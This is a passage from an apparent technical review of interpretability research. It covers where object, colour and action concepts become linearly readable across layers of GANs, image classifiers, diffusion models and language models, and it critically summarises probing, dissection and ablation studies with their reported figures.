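2. They took the input vectors of the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring pictures and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups. The direction n at right angles to the boundary should strengthen the property.
3. They moved new vectors along n and measured how much the property increased in the resulting pictures.

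The measure was

Δs = average of max(F(G(z + λn)) − F(G(z)), 0)

where z is the input vector, G the generator, F the classifier's score for the property, and λ the size of the step. For the comparison between layers, they moved the vector only at the layers they were testing. The formula replaces every decrease with zero, so even a change that raised and lowered scores at random would get a positive result. The values are useful mainly for comparing layers with one another.

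In a 14-layer StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, each kind of property responded most at a different stage. Yang and colleagues also showed edited pictures to 20 people and asked which group of layers had produced the most appropriate change:

| Property | Layers | Relative depth | Answers choosing these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room layout | 1–2 | 0–14% | 95% |
| Kind of objects | 3–6 | 14–43% | 90% |
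| Attributes, such as lighting | 7–12 | 43–86% | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 13–14 | 86–100% | 75% |

Changes to the first two layers affected only the layout, even when the researchers moved the vector in the direction for objects, lighting or colour. In BigGAN, another generator that receives its input at every layer, attributes responded better to changes in the last six of its 12 layers than to changes in the first six.

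The object range of 14 to 43% includes the kitchen generator's peak at 33% and overlaps with layers 4 to 7 of the living-room generator. This agreement is encouraging because the methods are very different. One detects units whose activity has the shape of an object, and the other finds the layers at which changing the input turns a bedroom into a living room. The networks are less independent than the methods, though, because StyleGAN and the Progressive GAN both start with a 4×4 grid and double it in steps. In both, layers 3 to 6 work on 8×8 and 16×16 grids.

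The layers are better described as running from layout to detail than from abstract to concrete. Early layers set where large things go, and later layers add detail within that arrangement. The attributes that Yang and colleagues changed at layers 7 to 12 included how cluttered a room looked, which is arguably more abstract than whether it contains a bed.

For the common-order view, this sequence is a problem, because generators settle objects before colours, the reverse of the usual account of classifiers.

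### What the generator's first layers contain

A Progressive GAN's input vector determines the whole picture, so the network's first layer must contain the information about objects in a form that isn't visible in single units.

For example, let o be 1 if the picture will contain an oven and 0 if not, and define w the same way for a window. Suppose one unit outputs a = o + w and another outputs b = o − w. When a is 1, the picture has an oven or a window but not both, and a alone does not tell us which. When b is 0, it has both or neither. Since neither unit tracks ovens on its own, network dissection could find nothing in a layer like this. But a + b = 2o, so a linear probe that reads both units can detect ovens with 100% accuracy.

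The boundaries that Yang and colleagues fitted are in effect linear probes on the generator's input. In a bedroom StyleGAN, the least accurate probe, for "railroad", still separated high-scoring from low-scoring pictures 72.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe only had to separate extreme cases. Bedrooms also don't contain railroads, so the probe had presumably found some other feature that happened to raise the classifier's railroad score. Better evidence comes from a Progressive GAN, where moving the input vector along some of these directions changed the matching properties of the finished bedroom. So for some properties of a whole scene, a linear direction already exists at 0% depth, long before single units match objects.

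Properties of a particular place in the picture are another matter, because the input vector has no positions. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether a linear map could tell what each pixel shows, such as hair, a nose or a wall. They enlarged the maps from every internal layer to the size of the finished image, so that each pixel had a long list of activations, and then computed

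S = Σᵢ Tᵢ · upsample(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the output of layer i, Tᵢ is a matrix of learned weights, and S gives every pixel a score for each category. Segmentation networks supplied the correct answers for 51,200 generated images, and the researchers tested the map on 10,000 others.

The linear map did almost as well as more complex ones. On faces from StyleGAN2, a newer version of StyleGAN, it had a mean IoU of 79.7%, compared with 81.0% for the better of two non-linear networks given the same activations. The largest gap in mean IoU was on StyleGAN bedrooms, at 39.9% against 43.3%. With only 16 labelled images, the map for faces reached 88% of its full score. Rare, small things such as earrings were harder, with the linear map scoring 22.8% and the better non-linear network 34.0%. Some concepts may not have a fully linear form, or may need more examples.

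These scores show that the generator's activations as a whole encode objects in a nearly linear way. They don't show how this varies with depth, because the map uses all the layers at once. Xu and Zheng also examined individual layers. They judged that training a separate map on each would take too many resources, so they trained all the maps together, with an added penalty for each layer's errors, and published the results as pictures without scores. In those pictures, outlines became sharper from input to output, and the layers with the most recognizable content were often near the middle. This roughly agrees with the dissection results, but the pictures are too imprecise to distinguish a peak at 33% from one at 50%.

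StyleGAN feeds its input vector in again at later layers, so information can bypass any one layer, as it can through the skip connections of a U-Net. The activations at layer 6 alone need not determine the colours of the finished picture, because later layers can get the colours from the input vector.

### Whether the networks use the matching units

A unit could match trees without having any effect on the output, so Bau and colleagues also switched units off. In the classifier, they measured how well the network could tell each kind of scene from all the others, a test on which guessing gives 50%. For "ski resort", the four units in layer 13 whose removal did the most damage matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The effects of removing larger groups were striking:

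- Removing those four units reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.
- Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 categories fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.
- Removing the other 492 units and keeping those 20 left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%, but reduced accuracy over all categories to 2.1%.

The pattern held across the 365 categories. Removing a category's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0% on average. To keep the test fair, the researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on images they had set aside. Units that were important to many categories also tended to match concepts more closely.

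In the generator, the researchers chose units by how well they matched a concept instead of by their effect. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees from layer 4 of a generator of church scenes erased 53.3% of the tree pixels in 10,000 pictures and left other objects unchanged. Where trees disappeared, the generator produced the walls and windows that would have stood behind them, so the layer evidently contained more information about the scene than the finished picture shows.

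Nearly half of the tree pixels survived, so other units must also contribute to trees. How much survives depends on the object and the scene. In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains and windows by switching off 20 units for each. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller or sparser but rarely eliminated them. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms.

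A later experiment on a classifier shows that matched units may account for only part of a concept's influence. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, examined a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. They identified 40 of the 512 units in its penultimate layer as matching irrelevant features such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin, and removed them. When they then added a red tint to images without melanoma, accuracy still fell by more than 20%. The network was still using redness through units the labels had not picked out. The ski-resort experiment may have worked so well partly because the researchers chose units by their effect on accuracy, which identifies useful units whether or not they have a recognizable label.

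These experiments show that both kinds of network use many of the matching units. They are much weaker evidence about the depth at which the concept matters most, because Bau and colleagues removed units only from layer 13 of the classifier and layer 4 of the church generator, and did not check whether the effect was smaller at other layers.

One experiment in the 2018 study followed an effect through the network by forcing on 20 door units at single positions in layer 4 of the church generator. A door appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window, but not if it was in the sky or on a tree. The disturbance grew through the following layers, peaked at layer 12, and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So activating the door units at layer 4 is not enough to produce a door, and the next several layers affect whether one appears. That fits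 the distributed view better than the idea that a single layer determines which objects the generator produces.

### Whether other classifiers show the same rise

The finding that object units become more common towards the network's last layers comes from one VGG-16 trained on scenes. The broadest check is *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 162 networks, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Many of the 162 were trained without labels.

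Mahner and colleagues measured how similarly each network represented every pair of 22,248 photographs of objects, rather than examining single units. They broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each giving every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things. For each of 1,059 representative dimensions, people judged whether the 64 photographs with the highest weights had an object or idea in common, a similar appearance, both or neither.

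Mahner and colleagues did their main analysis on the penultimate layer and repeated it at three earlier depths. The deeper the layer, the more semantic content its dimensions had, meaning shared objects or ideas. This supports the pattern that Bau and colleagues found and avoids two weaknesses of their test, because it doesn't require a fixed list of concepts or single units that line up with them. The judgements were somewhat noisy, with the median rater agreeing with the majority 67% of the time. The penultimate layer was also the deepest one examined, so this study, too, doesn't show what happens in the final layer.

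It also weakens one explanation of the pattern. If semantic content rose only because the last layer has to output labels, networks trained without labels should not show the rise. But the reported trend combines all the networks, so it could hide a difference between those trained with labels and those trained without. Another comparison in the study suggests that the training objective affects what a network represents in its penultimate layer. Among 25 copies of the same convolutional network, trained on the same images for different tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the dimensions that recurred most consistently in other models. The copy trained to remove noise had the least consistent ones. Across all 162 networks, people judged 80% of the most widely shared dimensions to be at least partly semantic, and could make no sense of 78% of the least shared. This comparison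 does not show whether the objective also changes the depth of the peak.

Dreyer and colleagues' SemanticLens is less useful for tracing a rise across layers, because most of their analysis concerns the penultimate layer. The method collects the image crops that activate a unit most strongly and passes them through a separate model trained to match images with text. The average similarity between the crops measures how clear the unit's theme is. In user studies, this and related measures correlated with human judgements at 0.74 or higher.

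They found large differences between the late layers of classifiers, even among networks trained on the same ImageNet labels. Convolutional ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. Narrow networks and a VGG-16 had more units that combined unrelated concepts. Training time also mattered. In one ResNet-50, a single unit responded to anything like a mop and helped identify both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A version trained more extensively had a unit specific to the dog. Penalizing large activations during training also made units clearer and less likely to mix concepts.

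The count of 51 object classes therefore depends on the layer's width, the length of training and other choices, as well as on depth. Counts in generators depend on such choices too. In the 2018 study, giving the competing network access to statistics about whole batches of images increased the number of objects, parts and materials with matching units in layer 4 by more than 40%. The number of object units in a layer also grew during training. Comparing layers within one network avoids most of these problems, so we can trust which layer has the highest count more than the count itself.

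### How far this supports a rule

The results rule out the simplest form of the common-order view, that objects always appear at the same relative depth, at least for single units. Under the same test, objects peak at a relative depth of 81% or later in a classifier and at 33% in a generator. One good counterexample is enough to rule out that view, and results from several generators and two methods support the same conclusion.

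The training-objective view predicted this difference. But a defender of a common order can count layers from the image instead of from the input. The classifier's peak is then 13 layers from the pixels and the generator's is 10. In both kinds of network, colours, edges and materials are close to the pixels and objects are further away. On this account, the two networks organize visual concepts in much the same order but run through it in opposite directions.

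The two accounts make different predictions about the classifier's last three layers. In the generator, object units become rarer again past the peak, in the layers furthest from the pixels. If the classifier mirrors the generator, objects should also become harder to read after layer 13, as the network combines them to classify the scene. If the output is what matters, objects that help distinguish between labels should stay easy to read through the last layer. Linear probes could settle this for the VGG-16 because they don't need spatial maps.

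Even then, the result would apply to only one classifier. The evidence on generators is also narrow, despite the number of experiments, because most of it comes from Progressive GANs and their successor StyleGAN, which enlarge the image in the same way.

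## Diffusion models, where depth and noise level both matter

Most of the evidence on generators so far comes from GANs. Diffusion models also output pixels, but they take many passes to do it, so they offer a second test of where a generator's concepts are easiest to read. The multiple passes also make the question harder to state, because a concept that is easy to read at layer 10 on one pass may be hard to read there on another.

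### Why a location needs two coordinates

The noisy image that the network receives in training is a weighted mix of a clean image x₀ and random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 to 0 as the step t goes from the clean image to pure noise. In many models, including the Stable Diffusion family of text-to-image generators, a separate network first compresses the image, and the diffusion process adds noise to the compressed version.

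To find out what a trained network represents, researchers usually take a real photograph, add noise up to some step t, run the network once and record the activations at each layer. Each combination of layer and noise level then needs its own probe, so 12 layers and 9 noise levels require 108 probes instead of 12.

The noise level matters because it changes the network's task. The network can only work out a rough layout when the input is almost pure noise, and it has only fine detail left to fill in when the input is almost clean. The prompt stays the same, and only the picture passes from one run of the network to the next. The network therefore has to compute "tree" afresh each time, and the layer where "tree" is clearest can change from run to run.

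Studies usually give the noise level as a percentage of the steps, but the same percentage can mean different amounts of noise in two models. Some models use the mixture x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, with t running from 0 to 1. At 10% of the steps, its ratio of signal to noise is 0.9² ÷ 0.1² = 81. Under the cosine schedule, a common alternative, the ratio at 10% is about 35.

The prompt also affects the activations. If it names the object in the photograph, a probe may only be recovering information from the prompt, so most of the studies below used an empty or generic prompt.

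### Why the bottleneck need not contain everything

With skip connections, the output of decoder stage k in a U-Net is

d_k = F_k(d_{k−1}, e_k)

where F_k is the stage's computation and e_k is the copy from the encoder.

Suppose the network is removing faint noise from a photograph of a red car. The car's exact outline and shade of red are present in the encoder's first stages, and skip connections carry them directly to the last decoder stages, so the bottleneck doesn't have to store either.

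Skip connections change how to interpret a probe that does better in the decoder than at the bottleneck. Without them, a better score at a later layer means the information has become easier to read. In a U-Net, the decoder may also have received information through skip connections that the bottleneck never had. Probe scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

The bottleneck also has spatial positions, unlike a GAN's input vector. In Schaerf's example, it is an 8×8 grid of vectors, and the top-left vector mainly represents the top left of the image. So even the most compressed layer has no single vector for the whole scene.

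Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have four encoder blocks, a bottleneck block and four decoder (up-sampling) blocks. The bottleneck is the fifth of the nine blocks, at about 56% of the depth, and the second up-sampling block is the seventh, at about 78%. These percentages are approximate because the blocks contain different numbers of layers.

### Objects and colours in Stable Diffusion

Early work on smaller diffusion models found semantic information at the bottleneck. Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, tested whether this also held for Stable Diffusion. They used photographs of 1,854 objects, for which 12,340 people had made 4.7 million judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. An earlier analysis had reduced these judgements to 45 dimensions, with labels such as "green", "circular" and "string-related".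 Linhardt and colleagues averaged each block's activations over the image and used linear regression to predict each dimension from these averages.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, at 20% noise, most of the concepts were easiest to predict from the second up-sampling block. The exceptions were red, green and yellow, which could be predicted from shallower layers, further from the bottleneck. The other concepts were easiest to predict at similar depths, which gives little support to the idea that more abstract concepts need deeper layers.

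The results for colour show why locating a concept requires both depth and noise level. Above 50% noise, colours became easier to predict from the bottleneck and the blocks on either side of it. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that colour matters to these blocks only in the early steps of generation, when the input is very noisy. Most other concepts stayed about equally easy to predict up to 40% noise, then became harder to predict.

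They also ran the odd-one-out test on the model itself, taking its two most similar activations as the matching pair. The second up-sampling block did best again, but matched people's choices only 43% of the time. Guessing gives 33%, and the highest possible score is about 67% because people disagree with one another. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the bottleneck did almost as well as the second up-sampling block. So the bottleneck's disadvantage depends on the model version, even within one family.

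### Breeds, broad categories and plankton

The best layer may also depend on how fine a distinction the concept requires. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) compared photographs of cat and dog breeds with collections of more varied objects. They trained small convolutional classifiers on the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using an empty prompt. At 2.5% noise, the classifiers identified the breed 88.6% of the time from the second up-sampling block and 70.0% from the bottleneck. Accuracy dropped sharply at the third up-sampling block.

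They also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct activations using only a few units at a time (32 here), in the hope that each unit would match one visual property. Units trained on the bottleneck grouped pets by position in the photograph. Units trained on the second up-sampling block grouped them by breed, and units trained on the third grouped them by textures such as grass.

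For Caltech-101, a collection of varied objects such as sailing ships and elephants, the bottleneck units were the ones that grouped images by class. Kim and colleagues measured this by taking the ten images that activated a unit most strongly and calculating the standard deviation of their class numbers. Lower values are meant to indicate purer units:

| Layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
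|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First up-sampling block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second up-sampling block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.30 |
| Third up-sampling block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

This measure is questionable because class numbers are arbitrary labels. A unit that responds equally to classes 1 and 2 scores 0.5, while one that responds equally to classes 1 and 31 scores 15, although both mix two classes. The pet scores are also close to chance, since ten photographs drawn at random from the 37 breeds would score about 10. The breed classifiers are much better evidence for the second up-sampling block than this table is.

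The differences for Caltech-101 are too large to dismiss in the same way. But when Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on Caltech-101, the second up-sampling block was again the best layer, though it beat the bottleneck by much less than it did for pets. The bottleneck therefore seems to be better only in how neatly its single units match broad categories.

The noise level had a similar effect. Units matched breeds best at 2.5% noise and Caltech-101 categories best at 20%. Moderate noise hides small details while leaving the overall shape visible, which may be enough to recognize an elephant but not to tell two terrier breeds apart.

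The most complete published grid of layers and noise levels comes from a much smaller model. Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026), in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, trained a U-Net on greyscale images of plankton, without labels or text. They then fitted linear probes for 70 classes at 12 points in the decoder. These are some of the accuracies on test images:

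| Point in the decoder | Grid | 0.1% noise | 2.5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16×16 | 89.6% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 16×16 | 92.1% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 32×32 | 90.2% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| 9 | 64×64 | 75.0% | 72.1% | 79.0% |
| 12 | 128×128 | 49.8% | 41.4% | 30.1% |

At point 3, accuracy differs by less than one percentage point between these noise levels, but at 2.5% noise it is 51 percentage points lower at the last point than at point 3. Noise has a much larger effect near the output, where accuracy falls from 49.8% to 30.1% as the noise increases. Because the effect of noise depends on the layer, researchers may miss the best combination if they choose the best layer at one noise level and then the best noise level at one layer. Above 10% noise, accuracy fell sharply.

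Part of the decline towards the output comes from the readout. The probes used the average of each map, and the number of maps falls from 512 at the start of the decoder to 64 at the end, so later probes had fewer inputs. The readout can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy at 2.5% noise fell from 59.4% to 41.4% across the last three points, which all have 64 maps.

Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues didn't probe the encoder or the bottleneck. They argue that the bottleneck is too compressed to retain the small parts that distinguish species. That is plausible, but probing the first decoder point, just after the bottleneck, gave 88.9% accuracy, so the bottleneck may not be much worse than the best layer.

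### The same layer in two versions of a model

The agreement on the second up-sampling block is less clear when its layers are examined separately. In *Diffusion Hyperfeatures*, Luo, Dunlap and colleagues (2023) tested whether activations could match corresponding parts of two objects, such as the headlights of two cars. For a point in one image, they found the point in the other with the most similar activations. They numbered the decoder's layers 1 to 12, and layers 4 to 6 make up the second up-sampling block.

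In versions 1.3 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, layer 4 was clearly the best. In version 2.1, it did extremely poorly, while layers 5 and 6 did well. Luo and colleagues found that layer 4 of version 2.1 also encoded each point's position in the picture. It separated birds from their background, but also the top left of the picture from the bottom right.

Layer 4 may still have contained information about parts. Finding the most similar activations uses every dimension at once, so a strong signal about position can hide a weaker one about headlights. A linear probe could learn to ignore position, and averaging over the whole image, as Linhardt and colleagues did, removes much of the information about it. This may be why they found the second up-sampling block best in version 2.1, even though one of its layers did badly at matching points.

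Luo and colleagues also trained a network to combine all 12 layers at 11 noise levels, using learned weights. It matched 72.6% of points correctly, compared with 58.8% for layer 4 alone. With all 12 layers but only one noise level, it matched 63.7%. Much of the useful information was therefore spread across noise levels as well as layers. Joining all the layers without learned weights gave only 52.1%, less than layer 4 alone.

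The weights differed between versions. In version 1.5, the network relied most on layers 4 and 5, with the highest weight at 20% of the steps. In version 2.1, it relied on layers 5 to 7, with the highest weight at 10%. Both versions have the same general design and training objective, so the design and objective don't determine exactly which layer is best.

### Replacing activations during generation

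Models differed more in Schaerf's layer-swapping experiment. Each swap replaced one layer's activations in one picture with those from a second picture at every denoising step. The layer affected structure if the first picture took on the second's composition, and content if the object changed.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the most important layers were late in the encoder. Its content layers came after its surface-detail layers, the reverse of the order in most of the other models. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor, had its most important layers at the bottleneck and early in the decoder. Kandinsky, another text-to-image model, had all its important layers in the decoder. The same division into structure, content and surface appeared in newer transformer-based models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

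Luo and colleagues found the decoder's layer 4 best at matching parts in the group that includes version 1.4, but that version's most influential layers are in the encoder. Skip connections may explain some of this difference, because a change in the encoder can reach the output through both the bottleneck and the copies sent to the decoder. The swaps covered all noise levels at once, so we can't tell from them whether a layer affects structure on early passes and surface detail on later ones.

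A different method gives a similar location for SDXL. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, used 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories. For each prompt i, the procedure computed

d_i = average activations with prompt i − average activations with an empty prompt

and then the cosine similarity of every pair d_i and d_j, which measures how closely their directions match. If the network separates animals from art styles, "dog" and "cat" should have a higher similarity than "dog" and "Monet". The average similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 within categories and 0.27 to 0.33 between them. The separation was clearest near the bottleneck and at high noise.

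The effect is modest. The ratio of similarity within categories to similarity between them is 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network, compared with 1.42 for the finished pixels. At high noise the input contains almost no picture, so any difference between "dog" and "Monet" has to come from the prompt. Unlike a probe on a photograph, Bradley's test therefore shows where the network separates the concepts it is prompted to draw, which need not be where it best recognizes what is already in an image.

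### Diffusion transformers

A U-Net changes its grid size and number of maps from stage to stage, so it is hard to separate the effect of depth from the effect of resolution. Diffusion transformers avoid this problem. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) studied SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers and no long skip connections. Every layer works on the same 16×16 grid of patches, with 1,152 numbers per patch.

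Linear probes for the ImageNet categories improved up to layer 20, or 71% of the depth, and then declined quickly. Resolution and width stay constant across the layers, so neither can explain this rise and fall. Yu and colleagues suggest that the last layers have to represent less of the image's meaning in order to produce fine detail. However, SiT generates pictures from ImageNet category labels, so its training involved the categories that the probes had to predict, unlike the plankton network's training.

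Kim and colleagues found an earlier peak in DiT, a diffusion transformer with nearly the same design. Of the five blocks they compared on pet breeds, block 14 of 28 had the purest units. Their classifiers were also slightly more accurate there (88.6%) than at block 10 (87.5%). The two results differ in the images, the measure and the training objective, any of which could explain the gap between a peak at 50% depth and one at 71%.

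Yu and colleagues then tried to improve generation by supervising one of the layers. DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, gives a much better representation for recognizing objects than SiT does. They added a term to the training loss that rewards a chosen layer for predicting DINOv2's representation of the clean image:

L = L_denoising + λ · L_alignment

where λ sets the weight of the new term. They trained separate copies of a 24-layer SiT, each with a different layer aligned, and measured the quality of the pictures by FID. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

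| Aligned layer | Relative depth | FID | Probe accuracy at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8 | – |
| 6 | 25% | 10.3 | 66.2% |
| 8 | 33% | 10.0 | 68.1% |
| 10 | 42% | 10.5 | 68.6% |
| 12 | 50% | 11.2 | 69.4% |
| 14 | 58% | 11.6 | 70.0% |
| 16 | 67% | 12.1 | 71.1% |

The probes kept getting better at reading categories up to layer 16, the deepest layer tested, but aligning layer 8 produced the best pictures. Yu and colleagues think that aligning an early layer leaves more of the network free to work on detail. The choice of layer mattered less than aligning one at all, since even the worst choice reduced FID from 18.8 to 12.1.

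Each copy kept the same aligned layer throughout training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the best depth to align differs between the start and the end.

### Two video generators with different peaks

In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) examined two much more capable text-to-video models, Google DeepMind's Veo 3 and the open-weight Wan 2.2. They first used nearest-neighbour alignment to compare each model's activations for 1,024 videos with a language model's activations for the videos' captions.

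Alignment in Wan 2.2 peaked once, at about 25% of the model's depth. In Veo 3 it peaked twice, early and late, and dipped halfway through. Both models aligned best at 60% noise. The videos, captions and method were the same, so the difference in depth must come from the models. King and colleagues compare Veo 3's pattern to that of large transformers whose representations expand, contract and expand again, but they don't settle on a cause.

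To test for particular concepts, King and colleagues also trained linear probes on Veo 3 to recognize 174 kinds of action, such as pouring something into something else. The probes did best at about 70% of the depth and 60% noise, within the second peak. A more flexible probe that uses attention did best slightly deeper and at lower noise. They didn't run these probes on Wan 2.2, so we don't know whether actions are also easiest to read at 25% in that model.

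Veo 3's late layers were also good for estimating geometry. Objects' distance from the camera was easiest to estimate at around 80% depth and 30% noise, and camera movement at around 75% depth and 60% noise. Geometry didn't peak well before actions, though we might expect it to if simple visual properties always came before abstract ones. Distance and camera movement could still have become readable earlier, since these results only show where they were easiest to estimate.

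The performance of all the probes in the study dropped sharply at the deepest layers. King and colleagues conclude that the network discards abstract information at the end to reconstruct the pixels, though the information may still be there and only be harder for the probes to read.

### Whether the text encoder supplies the concepts

A text-to-image model contains a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a separate denoiser, which removes the noise. The denoiser receives the text vectors through attention. One possible explanation for the human-like concepts in such models is that the text encoder supplies them and the denoiser only renders them. If so, it would be a mistake to look for the denoiser's own "concept layer", because each layer would only show how much of the prompt had reached it.

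Some of Linhardt and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the odd-one-out test, the text vectors for the objects' names matched people's choices 48.5% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The denoiser's best block reached 43.3% when given the photographs without a prompt. In version 1.5, though, the denoiser scored slightly higher than the text vectors, at 45.3% against 44.3%.

Prompting the denoiser with "a photo of a" followed by the object's name made the most difference at high noise. Without the prompt, the denoiser's agreement with people fell as noise hid the picture, but with it, agreement remained steady. In version 2.1, agreement improved most in the bottleneck and the blocks next to it. But the prompt contains the answer, so the improvement shows only that the object's name reached those blocks.

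Changing the text encoder may also change which layers are useful. The best layers for matching points differ between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and Luo and colleagues suspect this is because version 2.1 has a larger text encoder. But the two versions also had different training data, so comparing them can't isolate the encoder's effect.

Gen4U is a strong test of the claim that the denoiser has no such concepts of its own. King and colleagues gave Veo 3 the same prompt, "A video of a scene", with every video, and using an empty prompt instead made no significant difference. Because the text encoder produced identical vectors for every video, it could not help distinguish pouring from pretending to pour. The denoiser's activations still aligned with the captions, and linear probes could recognize the actions, so that information must have come from the video at test time.

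Text may still have influenced Veo 3's denoiser during training. The model learned from captioned videos, and the captions may have taught the denoiser which differences matter. The plankton network learned without any text and still separated 70 classes with 92.4% accuracy, so a denoiser can learn to distinguish visual categories from images alone. But plankton classes are defined mostly by shape, so the result may not extend to concepts such as "food" that group things that look different. A better test would be to train two copies of a video model, one with captions and one without, and run the same probes on both.

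Training to generate video seems to have given Veo 3's denoiser a good representation of actions, but a weaker one of the many objects a person would mention when describing a photograph. King and colleagues trained a small language model to write captions from the denoiser's activations and compared the results with those from SigLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text. Veo 3 did much better on videos of simple actions, scoring 290 against 205 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. On ordinary photographs it scored 102 at best, against 118 for SigLIP.

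Prompts also added little when the picture was nearly clean. When Kim and colleagues replaced the empty prompt with a guess at the image's content, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.0% on pets and stayed at 65% on types of aircraft. So the text encoder probably supplies much of the content at high noise, when the picture shows little of it, while at lower noise the denoiser can recognize the content from the picture.

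### What holds across models

The table shows the best location in each model according to the main tests. The relative depths for U-Nets are approximate.

| Model and test | Best layer | Relative depth | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, most of 45 concepts | Second up-sampling block | 78% | 20% (only level compared here) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, pet breeds | Second up-sampling block | 78% | 2.5% |
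| Plankton U-Net, 70 classes | Third point in the decoder | 59% | 2.5% |
| SDXL, separation of prompts | Near the bottleneck | About 50% | High |
| DiT, pet breeds | Block 14 of 28 | 50% | 2.5% |
| SiT-XL/2, ImageNet categories | Layer 20 of 28 | 71% | – |
| Wan 2.2, alignment with captions | – | 25% | 60% |
| Veo 3, actions | – | 70% | 60% |

The most consistent result is that the last layers are a poor place to read objects, categories and actions. Accuracy falls towards the output in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the plankton network, SiT and Veo 3, which include both U-Nets and transformers. No single depth works for all the models, and a rule such as "read at 70%" would miss the only peak in Wan 2.2. The best noise level also varies. In tests with real images and uninformative prompts, it ranges from 2.5% to 60% of the steps and is never near pure noise.

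Most of these peaks are much later than the GAN's peak at 33%. This is expected because a GAN starts from a vector, whereas a diffusion model starts from a noisy picture and has to interpret it before improving it. A diffusion model's input and output are both pixels. The training-objective view and the idea that objects are always clearest some distance from the pixels both predict that concepts will be clearest before the last layers. Diffusion models fit both accounts, so we can't use them to determine which one explains the difference between classifiers and GANs.

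## The depth at which concepts become readable in language models

The idea that a network works out simple properties of a text before abstract ones goes back to research on BERT, whose early layers seemed to handle grammar and later layers meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes this order as an emerging consensus about large language models, although its own measurements confirm it only partly. The view that concepts appear in a common order is most likely to be right for language models, because most of them share one basic design and one training objective. If concepts don't appear in a stable order there, we should hardly expect one across classifiers and image generators.

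### Nine tasks in nine models

Jin and colleagues probed two Gemma models, two LLaMA-2 models and five Qwen models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and 18 to 40 layers. They used nine sets of yes-or-no questions in three groups:

- Factual tasks ask whether statements are true. One set covers the locations of cities, one covers common knowledge, and one, called Counterfact, covers more varied facts.
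- Emotional tasks ask whether film reviews are positive (two sets), whether headlines are sarcastic and whether tweets are hateful.
- Inferential tasks need several steps. StrategyQA has questions such as "Do hamsters provide food for any animals?", and the coin puzzles ask whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others haven't.

At each layer they trained a linear probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. Their jumping and converging points can differ widely, so the table instead shows the onset and peak calculated from the accuracies they published for six depths: the first layer, 25%, 50%, 67%, 83% and the last layer. The first figure is the onset, with a threshold of 95%, and the second is the peak.

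| Task | Gemma-7B | LLaMA-7B | Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 25%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 67% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 25%, last | 25%, last | 50%, 50% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 25%, 67% | 25%, 50% | 25%, 50% |
| Counterfact | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 67% |
| StrategyQA | 67%, 67% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 67% |
| Coin puzzles | 67%, 67% | 50%, 50% | 67%, 83% |

The concepts become readable in a rough order, with onsets at 25 to 50% depth for sentiment and sarcasm and 50 to 67% for the two inferential tasks. But sarcasm becomes readable before city locations in two of the three models, which is odd if abstract concepts need more layers than simple facts. Probes can probably detect much of the sarcasm from the headlines' wording, since at the first layer they already classified about 71% of headlines correctly, compared with 48 to 59% for city locations.

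The depths at which concepts became readable varied more than their order. LLaMA-13B and Qwen-14B both have 40 layers, and at 50% depth the probes for Counterfact scored about 80% in each. At 25% depth they scored 76% in LLaMA but only 62% in Qwen. Within a family, probe scores usually levelled off at a shallower relative depth in larger models, though the reverse was true for the coin puzzles in Qwen.

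The depth also depends on factors unrelated to the concept. When Jin and colleagues put a meaningless string ("aaa" or "bbb") before each film review or headline, accuracy in Gemma-2B took more layers to level off. Storing each of the model's weights in only 8 bits had a similar effect.

### One concept from onset to decline

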